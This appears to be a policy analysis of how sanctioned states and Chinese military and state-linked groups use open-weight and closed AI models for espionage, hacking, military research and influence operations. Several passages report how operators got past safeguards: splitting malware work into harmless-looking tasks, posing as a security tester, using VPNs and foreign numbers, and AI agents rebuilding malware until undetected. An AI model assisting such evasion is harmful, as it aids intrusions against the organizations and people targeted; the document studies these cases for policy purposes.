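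OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in any of the three countries, and sanctions make it hard for Russians to pay Western companies. Open weights avoid both problems. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports which models businesses used on Yandex AI Studio, a Russian cloud platform. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the platform's tokens, Alibaba's Qwen models 21.2%, DeepSeek's 13.5% and OpenAI's gpt-oss 7.5%. Yandex could host gpt-oss for Russian customers without OpenAI's permission because OpenAI had published the weights.

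Many of these customers probably just want a cheap model. The figures show how easily Russians can get foreign open models, but not how much Russian spies depend on them.

### Domestic models and the chips behind them

Russia has the largest AI industry of the three. Its developers trained some of their models from scratch and built others by further training foreign open models on Russian text.

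| Model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat Ultra Preview | Sber, Russia's largest bank | None, trained from scratch |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite | Yandex | None, trained from scratch |
| T-pro 1.0 | T-Technologies, which owns T-Bank | Qwen |
| RuadaptQwen2.5-32B | Russian researchers | Qwen |
| Zero-Mistral-Small-24B | Russian developers | Mistral |
| Dorna | Part AI, an Iranian company | Meta's Llama 3 |

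Sber published the weights of its GigaChat model in November 2025, according to Business Report's *Europe’s largest open-source AI release* (2025). *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sber's earlier models, lists T-pro 1.0 among the Russian adaptations of foreign models. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes the small Lite version of YandexGPT as fully pre-trained, but *GigaChat Family* criticizes Yandex for revealing little about how it trained the YandexGPT family. Some of the 54% that Yandex counts as its own could therefore also be based on foreign weights.

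The AI Alliance, a Russian industry group, presents a later version, T-Pro 2.1, as one of T-Technologies' own models and as part of Russia's "sovereign" AI. An adapted Qwen model is sovereign in the sense that Alibaba can't take it back. But a developer that relies on adapting foreign models can't make its next big improvement until someone abroad publishes better weights. North Korea has no known model comparable to Sber's.

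Smuggled and secretly rented chips don't appear in sales figures, so any count of the AI chips in these countries would be incomplete. The size of a model gives a minimum, though. SourceForge, a software directory, lists GigaChat 3 Ultra with 702 billion weights, of which 36 billion are active for any one token, and 14 trillion tokens of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active weight per token:

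*training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens*

That comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. At 25% efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have taken 3.4 million H800-hours and cost $6.8 million. Finishing in four months would have required about 1,200 chips, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI uses. DeepSeek used about as much computing to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, so on this measure Sber was 11 months behind a Chinese company that was itself short of chips.

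### Running a model takes far fewer chips

GigaChat 3 Ultra needs about 840 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight. Six H200 GPUs would hold it, and a standard server has eight. A state could run the model on one server, but would need about 150 servers for four months to train it. Smuggling one server, or renting one through a front company, is much easier than smuggling or renting 150. Anthropic's September report describes a team of Russian freelancers who were writing software for a swarm of attack drones and rented a GPU machine to train a vision model.

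The difference shrinks when a state wants to use a model heavily. Suppose one server processes 5,000 tokens a second. A full 100-million-token attempt on AISI's simulated network would occupy it for about five and a half hours, so it could make around 130 attempts a month. A state that wanted 13,000 attempts a month would need 100 servers with 800 chips, two-thirds as many as Sber used in its training run. Export controls can't stop a state from running attacks with an open model, but they can limit how many it runs.

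### Getting around the country bans

Hackers in all three countries also use closed American models. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian operators registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Russian drone developers connected through rented servers.

The most capable operators Anthropic described were Russian spies whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operators intervened mostly to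 adjust the agents' instructions.

The Iranian cases were more varied. One operator built Windows spyware using free accounts across 16 organizations, each with a single user. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the operator got further by breaking the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies built surveillance tools, and another account compiled handbooks for targeting US Navy ships. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* adds that APT42, an Iranian-backed group, used Gemini and other AI tools to find email addresses and write believable messages in local languages.

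Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that North Korea's APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test exploits for them. Google thought this work would have been impractical without AI.

These cases weaken the idea that sanctioned states depend on open weights. Banning a country does not keep out a professional intelligence service, and the Russian spies accomplished a great deal before Anthropic cut off their access.

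But they did it without Anthropic's strongest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, so a state that downloads it may get a better hacking model than the ones its operators are known to have used through false accounts. Nobody can cut off the state's access halfway through an operation.

People covered by the ban also get some of Claude's ability through Chinese models. Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Qwen is the most popular foreign model family on Yandex's platform.

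### What they have done with open models

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a program called LAMEHUG that hackers had emailed to government bodies in an attachment disguised as a ministry document. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to Russia's APT28, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. Once on a victim's computer, the malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to write one-line Windows commands that collected system information and documents, according to MITRE, an American research organization that catalogs hacking tools.

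APT28's malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, an American company that hosted Qwen on its own chips. Hugging Face could do this because Qwen's weights were public, but APT28 probably gained little from it. A programmer could have written the malware's commands in advance, and if the group had preferred to host the model itself, the 32 billion weights would have fit on a single H100.

North Korean hackers have gone further towards self-hosting. In August 2026, the South Korean security company Genians published an analysis of servers from which Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, controlled its malware. Kimsuky had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which are programs for running models locally. It had set up GPT4All to answer questions from a collection of documents, which would let it quickly search stolen files. It had also stored Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model,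 which could transcribe stolen recordings.

An operator in the same group typed a question in Korean about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, put it through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. The group may have chosen local models for documents it wanted to keep private and a stronger commercial model for technical questions.

Genians found many saved web pages in Korean that explained the basics of AI programming, and judged that Kimsuky was still learning. It found no sign that the group was training models. Genians doesn't name the models Kimsuky ran, but people mostly use these three programs for small models. Kimsuky's members are experienced hackers, but they may not be able to run a model with 3 trillion weights across 16 chips.

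Closed services are unsuitable for some purposes. The Russian freelancers wanted a small language model on board each drone to decide whether to attack, observe or return. A drone that may lose its radio link can't rely on a model in a data center. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

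### One Russian service's options

Suppose a Russian intelligence service wants a model to find exploitable flaws in foreign software and pick out useful documents from stolen email. Suppose also that a Chinese developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of its new model.

| Option | Flaws found per month | Useful documents found per month |
|---|---|---|
| A closed American model, through false accounts | 16 | Too risky to use |
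| The new model, hosted by its Chinese developer | 24 | Too risky to use |
| A domestic model such as GigaChat | 10 | 800 |
| An older Chinese open model on the service's own chips | 18 | 900 |
| The new model on the service's own chips | 30 | 950 |

The American model is the best and would find 40 flaws in an uninterrupted month, but bans and refusals reduce that to 16. The Chinese developer's downloadable model would find 30. The hosted version is just as good, but the state would find only 24 flaws with it because it won't reveal its most sensitive targets to the developer. The hosted version is still the state's best alternative to the downloadable one, so the open-weight release adds six flaws a month.

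If the service didn't have the new release, it would search stolen email with the older open model, so the release helps it find 50 more documents, or about 6%. Older open releases had already helped more. Without any open models, the service would have to rely on GigaChat, a domestic model, and would find only 800 documents. A country without a domestic model would have to use human readers.

The last column applies to a cautious intelligence service. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report were less careful and used Claude to organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A service willing to risk using a company's hosted model gains less from running its own.

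### Would China supply them anyway?

If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, China could still give its best models to Russia, Iran and North Korea privately. Some trade already gets around sanctions by passing through China. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong for European-made parts, and told a superior that the route passed through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) analyzed files from a hacker it linked to North Korea and found Chinese-language tools, Chinese infrastructure and possibly logistical support. Anyone can use Chinese tools, though, so the files don't prove that the Chinese government helped.

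Once a company publishes a model's weights, none of these states needs China's consent to use them. A private transfer requires someone in China to agree. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and it would risk American sanctions if it knowingly supplied North Korean hackers. The Chinese government could agree to help Russia but not North Korea, ask for something in return, or stop helping during a dispute. If it offered only a hosted service, it could also read the requests.

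The objection therefore reduces the gain from a release without eliminating it:

*expected gain = chance that China would refuse × gain if it refused*

Suppose China either hands over the new model's weights or refuses all help. If it refuses, a state with the results in the table uses the older open model and finds 18 flaws a month, so publishing the new weights adds 12. With a 10% chance of refusal, which might be reasonable for Russia, the expected gain from publication is 1.2 flaws a month. With a 60% chance, perhaps closer to North Korea's position, it is 7.2.

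The objection also doesn't apply to models from outside China. Russian companies got gpt-oss because OpenAI published it, and China had no control over that. But as long as Chinese open models remain stronger than American ones, a new American release will usually add little to what these states can already download.

### Do these states gain most?

No public case shows Russia, Iran or North Korea using one of the strongest open models in an attack. The known cases involve a coding model from 2024 and programs meant for desktop computers, while the most damaging operation ran on Claude. This is weak evidence that these states don't use the strongest open models, because self-hosted use is hard to detect and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month by early December.

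These states have more people than criminal gangs do to turn a new exploit into a long operation, and they can work for years on a target that will never pay. Gangs, however, can often rent chips from ordinary cloud companies. A state probably gains more than a gang from the largest models, which take a skilled team to run well, and from using open models for work it has to keep secret.

Russia is the best placed of the three to use a new release, but it also has the most alternatives. It has its own model, can buy Chinese services, and has spies who know how to get into American ones. Iran has fewer alternatives. Its government has also cut the country off from the global internet in crises, as it did during the war with Israel in June 2025. A model on domestic servers would have kept working during that shutdown, but a foreign account might not have.

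North Korea should gain most, because it has no comparable model of its own and can be least sure of Chinese help. But outsiders have described only one North Korean group's self-hosting in any detail, and that group was still reading tutorials. The country's gains from the next open-weight release may depend more on how quickly its hackers learn to run large models than on how good the new model is.

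## Chinese military and state-linked use of open models

The Chinese military uses open models widely, even though it should gain little when anyone publishes weights. Unlike Russia, Iran and North Korea, China has strong models of its own, built by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. The first case of military use to attract much attention involved an American model.

### ChatBIT

In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* described ChatBIT, a tool that Chinese researchers had built from one of Meta's Llama models. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions relevant to military decisions. Some of the six researchers worked at two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and others came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

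The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison slightly understates the work, because developers need trillions of tokens to train a model from scratch, which Meta had already done. Fine-tuning takes far less data, so open weights suit a small team.

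The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American academics had built from the same Llama model, according to Cheung (2024) in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis. That makes the claimed performance modest. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. It also accurately described the US Army Research Laboratory when asked about it, while Vicuna got it wrong.

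Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure is for Vicuna's performance in general conversation. A model trained on military dialogue should beat an ordinary chatbot on military questions, so the result is weak evidence of how ChatBIT would compare with GPT-4.

The accounts also disagree about which Llama the team used. Reuters named Llama 2, but another version of its story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), dates the model to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. Cheung also mentions Llama 2 but cites the research paper for the first LLaMA and gives the size of that model's training data, one trillion tokens. The team therefore probably used the first LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers before the files leaked in March 2023. If the team used the leaked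 files, ChatBIT did not depend on Meta's later decision to publish Llama 2.

Meta's license terms forbid using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. Meta separately called the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of its model irrelevant, given that China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

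ChatBIT was one of several such experiments. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Cheung reports that this raised the jamming system's score by about 25% to 31% in their simulation. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco studied how Llama 2 could control simulated troops in training exercises.

These papers show that Chinese military researchers adapted American models and that the license didn't stop them. ChatBIT's builders never claimed that the PLA put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm that it did.

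They also do not show whether the researchers needed Llama. By the time the ChatBIT paper appeared in 2024, Alibaba had published Qwen models of a similar size. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers saw Llama's shortage of Chinese-language data as a serious weakness, which would have made a Chinese model more attractive. The alternatives were poorer in early 2023, so a team that started then may have saved some months by using Llama, a much smaller gain than the headlines implied.

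### The turn to DeepSeek and Qwen

Chinese models then improved quickly. The Pentagon told Congress that progress in 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models (DefenseScoop, 2025). Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen.

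In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated use of DeepSeek, while one mentioned Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools within six months. The two counts aren't fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its findings early. Both are also small relative to the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement site posts each day, or more than four million in six months.

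The content of the notices is more informative than their number. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET analyzed thousands of AI-related PLA documents for *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In November 2026, two US House committees published more examples, which IANS summarizes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the buyer wanted | Models named | Source |
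|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to adapt and run on a military office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training range for hackers, with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
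| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and agent development on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

Much of this is office work. The May 2026 request shows most clearly why a military likes open weights, since a model on a network without internet access can't rely on a company's servers.

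Two H100s would be enough to run both models at 8 bits per weight, so the laboratory probably wanted sixteen in order to fine-tune the models or serve many users at once. "DeepSeek-70B" is most likely a Llama model with 70 billion weights that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. If so, the laboratory was still relying on Meta's weights under a Chinese name.

The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited the headquarters of Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, several times. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and could not say what the visitors discussed.

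PLA researchers say they chose DeepSeek because it needs relatively little computing power, runs on Huawei's chips, and could, they hope, be used on drones that lose contact with their base. Officials also like that it contributes to "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology.

Some claims about Chinese military use of open models are hard to take seriously. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. That comparison can't describe ordinary planning, because no team could assess a scenario in the roughly 17 seconds it allows for each. Reuters could not verify the researchers' claim.

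Some in the PLA also have doubts. According to Jamestown, experts at an army academy consider R1 too large for small drones and recommend the "more compact" V3, although the two models have the same number of weights. They also warn that V3 sometimes proposes overly aggressive target assignments. Other analysts worry that an enemy could study or manipulate an open model, which would make openness a risk for the model's users.

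The Chinese military also continues to use American models. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA very likely uses both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that military researchers have trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Hackers linked to the state

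The evidence about Chinese hackers is closer to actual operations. In August 2026 the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine work and develop malware, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, but said DeepSeek was popular because it performs well and hackers can customize it.

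NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* gives examples from scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

The doubling is weaker evidence than the logs. TeamT5's published remarks don't say what counts as an attack or which periods it compared, and there is no comparison group of hackers who didn't use AI. The groups may also have hired more people or received more orders. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's count of intrusion attempts against government networks rose by only about 10% between 2024 and 2025, from 2.4 million to 2.63 million a day. But that count measures something different and stops before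 2026, so it doesn't refute TeamT5.

Chinese hackers also use closed American models when they can. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organizations and had broken into several. The victims included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to TechNadu's summary, *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage*, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work while people chose the targets and approved important steps. MITRE reports that the tasks it did without human direction included scanning for weaknesses and collecting data.

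TeamT5 found a group called Slime22 using Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by posing as an engineer running a security test. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Western models were "highly sought-after" but their safeguards took much more effort to get around.

In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found an exposed server with 2,431 files from attacks on government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. The operators had also prepared fake versions of American local government websites. According to *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), Claude Code carried out commands and kept the sessions running, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning and wrote the scripts.

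The June case may not have been misuse of Claude, because Claude Code is a harness that users can connect to another company's model. Hunt.io later found an operator with this kind of setup. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes software that could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, and one of its settings ran a DeepSeek model through a harness made for Claude. If the operators in the June case did the same, their requests may never have reached one of Anthropic's models.

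That operator's settings also included a direct connection to DeepSeek's own paid service, which doesn't require open weights. TeamT5's published findings don't show how many of the hackers they cover used DeepSeek that way.

The cases differ greatly in how firmly they connect the hackers to the Chinese state.

| Case | Models | Claimed link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Claude | State-sponsored, "with high confidence" |
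| Grimfengxi, Huapi and Teleboyi (TeamT5) | DeepSeek, though only probably for Huapi | Affiliated with the government |
| June 2026 server (Hunt.io) | DeepSeek V4-Pro through Claude Code | "Consistent with" hackers based in China, but Hunt.io names no group |
| Operator with switchable models (Hunt.io) | Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek | None beyond the Chinese language and some of the targets |
| Lone hacker in Zhuhai (Unit 42) | Mostly DeepSeek | None |

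Anthropic makes the firmest claim, but bases it largely on account records that outsiders can't inspect. Others can also state a claim more strongly when they repeat it. For example, Deepwatch, another security company, labels the June 2026 campaign as suspected Chinese state-sponsored activity, which goes further than Hunt.io did.

Hunt.io's later case is a good reason for caution about attributing attacks to the Chinese state. The operator attacked Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party, which looks like espionage for the Chinese government. But the most extensive break-in was at a district government in Beijing, where the operator took 822 staff account records and some patients' health documents. A Chinese intelligence service would have little obvious reason to do that. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability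 Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the lone hacker in Zhuhai also had targets in China.

Investigators cannot always identify the model used in an attack. In July 2026, a tool running up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts in Taiwanese government systems over four days. The Israeli firm Dream analyzed the attack but could not determine which model the agents used. Lee argues that such gaps will grow as hackers switch to Chinese models, because the companies behind those models, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, don't report misuse.

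### What the Chinese state would have without open weights

How much the PLA gains from open weights depends on what it could use if Chinese companies kept their weights private. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. The PLA therefore depends on those companies whether or not they publish their weights. A company could install a private copy of its model on a military network, where the PLA could fine-tune it and use it without an internet connection. This would give the PLA the privacy and adaptability of open weights.

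Without open weights, a PLA unit would mainly lose time and money. Suppose a unit wants a model to translate 10,000 documents a month on an isolated network (the numbers are invented). With published weights, it can start after one month. Without them, it has to negotiate a contract and starts after four months. The release therefore lets it translate 110,000 documents in the first year instead of 80,000. From the second year on, the release saves it only the license fee.

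A Chinese company might refuse its own country's military, but it would be taking a considerable risk. Some companies may also have less to lose by agreeing than they did before. Alibaba, for example, is already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese "military companies", as Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) notes. That listing doesn't prove that Alibaba supplies Qwen to the PLA.

The companies that build tools for the PLA may gain more than the PLA does. Jamestown found that private firms, not state-owned ones, won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. A small supplier can download DeepSeek's model and bid for a contract without approaching the company. If it had to buy a private license, a larger company with better connections might win instead. The PLA would still get its tool, perhaps later and at a higher price.

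Hacking contractors are in a similar position. The security firm CyCraft found screenshots from a Chinese start-up with about ten people. The start-up sold hacking software to at least four groups for $44,500 to $74,000. Activity linked to one of those groups overlaps with Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. The start-up used ChatGPT to help decrypt a stolen message database.

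Such a company works for the state's hackers without having the state's resources. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3, and thinks the model is too expensive for hackers to run. Renting chips for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro costs roughly $8,100 a week, which an intelligence ministry could easily afford. For the start-up, a year at that price would use up the income from six to ten sales. The start-up resembles the moderately resourced attackers who are supposed to gain most, even though it serves one of the world's strongest states.

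The doubling in attacks that TeamT5 observed doesn't show how much such hackers gain from open weights, because the same doubling could occur whether their alternatives were good or poor. Suppose a group carried out 100 attacks a year before it adopted DeepSeek and 210 afterwards, and that AI caused the whole increase. If the group could have reached 200 through DeepSeek's paid service, the published weights account for only 10 of the extra 110 attacks. If DeepSeek would have banned the group, and its next-best option was a series of short-lived Claude accounts that allowed 150 attacks, the weights account for 60.

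DeepSeek's weak safeguards make the smaller figure more likely. Li said DeepSeek was popular because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", and hackers who use the company's own service benefit from that too. Only those who modify the model or want to hide their targets from DeepSeek need the weights. A hacker working for the Chinese government has less reason than a Russian spy to hide targets from a Chinese company, though some operations may be too secret to reveal even to a Chinese company.

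The PLA has little reason to repeat the ChatBIT experiment with a new American model now that stronger Chinese open models are available. It would have a reason if an American company released the weights of a model much stronger than any available in China, because the PLA could otherwise use that model only through false accounts. The advantage would probably last only the few months Chinese developers would need to catch up.

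These comparisons remove one release and leave the rest of Chinese AI unchanged. Luong argues that openness is part of the reason Chinese models are good, because wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. If so, the PLA's private copy of DeepSeek or Qwen would be weaker if Chinese companies had never published weights, though nobody has measured how much weaker. The Chinese military could therefore gain very little from any single release and still benefit considerably from the general practice of releasing models openly.

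## Open and closed models in influence operations

People linked to Chinese law enforcement also use DeepSeek and Qwen, but for influence operations. These are organized attempts to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind them. Governments, political movements, advertising agencies and individuals with a grudge run such operations.

Models can do most of the desk work in an influence operation. Operators use them to write and translate posts and articles, invent journalists and plan campaigns. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, an Istanbul technology company used Claude to profile Malaysian voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data and voter records. A Russian in the Central African Republic had it write radio station employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. A Kenyan operator asked it for spontaneous-looking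 tweets in batches of exactly 50. Claude doesn't generate images, so an operator in Bangladesh had it write image prompts, probably for another company's model.

### Why a small model is often enough

The lag of open models behind closed ones matters much less for propaganda than for hacking. A model can rewrite a news article with a political slant in a single request, and a mediocre result is still usable. Breaking into a network takes many correct steps in a row, so a model that is a few months behind may fail where a newer one succeeds.

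CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, probably writes its articles with an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) links the network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, and to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

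The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* cites early reporting that counted over 19,000 CopyCop articles a month. Suppose each rewrite takes 2,000 tokens, half to read the original and half to write the new version. Suppose also that a home computer writes 50 tokens a second and a commercial model costs $15 per million tokens. The home computer would finish a month's articles in about four and a half days, and the commercial model would cost $570 for the same work.

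The small model makes embarrassing mistakes. An "exclusive" on one CopyCop site ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Other articles included the model's replies that it didn't understand the instructions. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions. But the errors are also a sign of carelessness, because an editor who read the articles would have caught them.

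Some tasks need a more capable model. People working for media outlets of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and pose as him in live conversations with his contacts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama would probably struggle to sustain that impersonation in Persian. The largest open models of late 2026 could probably do it, but they are too large for a home computer.

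### What happened when operators switched

CopyCop moved from Western companies' AI services to its own server. A switch like this is a natural experiment because it changes the model but not the operator.

Dougan gave a reason for this at a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, where he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He blamed Western bias and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to retrain a Llama model. Money was probably not the reason, since commercial models are cheap for this work and the GRU reportedly helped pay for the server.

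CopyCop then set up at least 300 websites in roughly the first eight months of 2025 and started publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A model that never refuses may have helped it expand, but registering websites takes money and staff, and the network had the GRU's support for both. Many of the sites also did very little, and of 35 new ones aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished other outlets' news.

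The quality of the text doesn't seem to have improved with the new model, since Recorded Future describes a "continued presence" of leftover AI text. Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian networks, but gives no figures for its audience before and after the switch. The case shows that a propaganda network can stop using closed models and keep its audience, but not that the switch made the audience grow.

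*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a similar American case, in which at least 686 accounts on X used AI to reply to real users about US elections in the voices of conservatives. The network's posts revealed its use of AI both before and after it switched models. At first the accounts seemed to run on ChatGPT, because one post described its author as a model trained by OpenAI. By June 2024 some posts contained the phrase "Dolphin here!", according to NBC News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*. Dolphin is a family of uncensored open models that includes one of CopyCop's two likely models. Nobody has established why the operator switched, though OpenAI's ban on deceptive use is an obvious possible reason.

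OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT, a closed model, refused, but the campaign went ahead. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on it.

The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines as part of a much larger program with hundreds of staff. The reports don't prove that either model planned this campaign, since the staff could have planned it themselves. Either way, the refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most. Social media companies did more damage, removing almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to the user. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views.

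### Documented operations and their reach

Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a Category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform, while a Category 6 campaign triggers a policy response or violence. A Category 3 campaign reaches several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means that mainstream media have picked up the material.

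In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. The Russian operators secretly controlled the Social Research Center, a research organization whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was the employees' own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

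OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5, the first it had rated that high, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign content. People therefore produced much of the campaign's material.

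The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles attributed to seven invented journalists and to write batches of social media comments. Editors at about a dozen outlets accepted the articles, and one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments drew few likes or replies. The same people used the same AI service for both, so the difference in reach probably came from the outlets' existing readers.

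The best-known Chinese case comes from 399 leaked pages about GoLaxy, a company that a state research institute founded in 2010. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) says GoLaxy used tools including DeepSeek's open reasoning model to create fake personas, with Taiwan and Hong Kong as targets. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls the company directly. The documents describe GoLaxy's own claims about its abilities, which may be a sales pitch, and don't show how many people it persuaded. GoLaxy may have used DeepSeek's paid service instead of the open weights.

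| Operation | Models | How it came to light | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop (Russia) | Self-hosted Llama 3 | AI text left in articles, and a script Dougan showed in a television interview | No rating, but regular real engagement through influencers | Recorded Future |
| Reply bots on X (operator unknown) | ChatGPT, then Dolphin | Posts that named the model | No rating | NBC News |
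| Campaign against Takaichi (China) | Unclear, though the wider program ran DeepSeek and Qwen | A ChatGPT account | 108 views for the most-seen meme on the art site Pixiv | OpenAI |
| GoLaxy (China) | DeepSeek | Leaked documents | No measurement | Axios |
| Social Research Center (Russia) | ChatGPT | ChatGPT accounts | Category 5 | Bot Mutiny |
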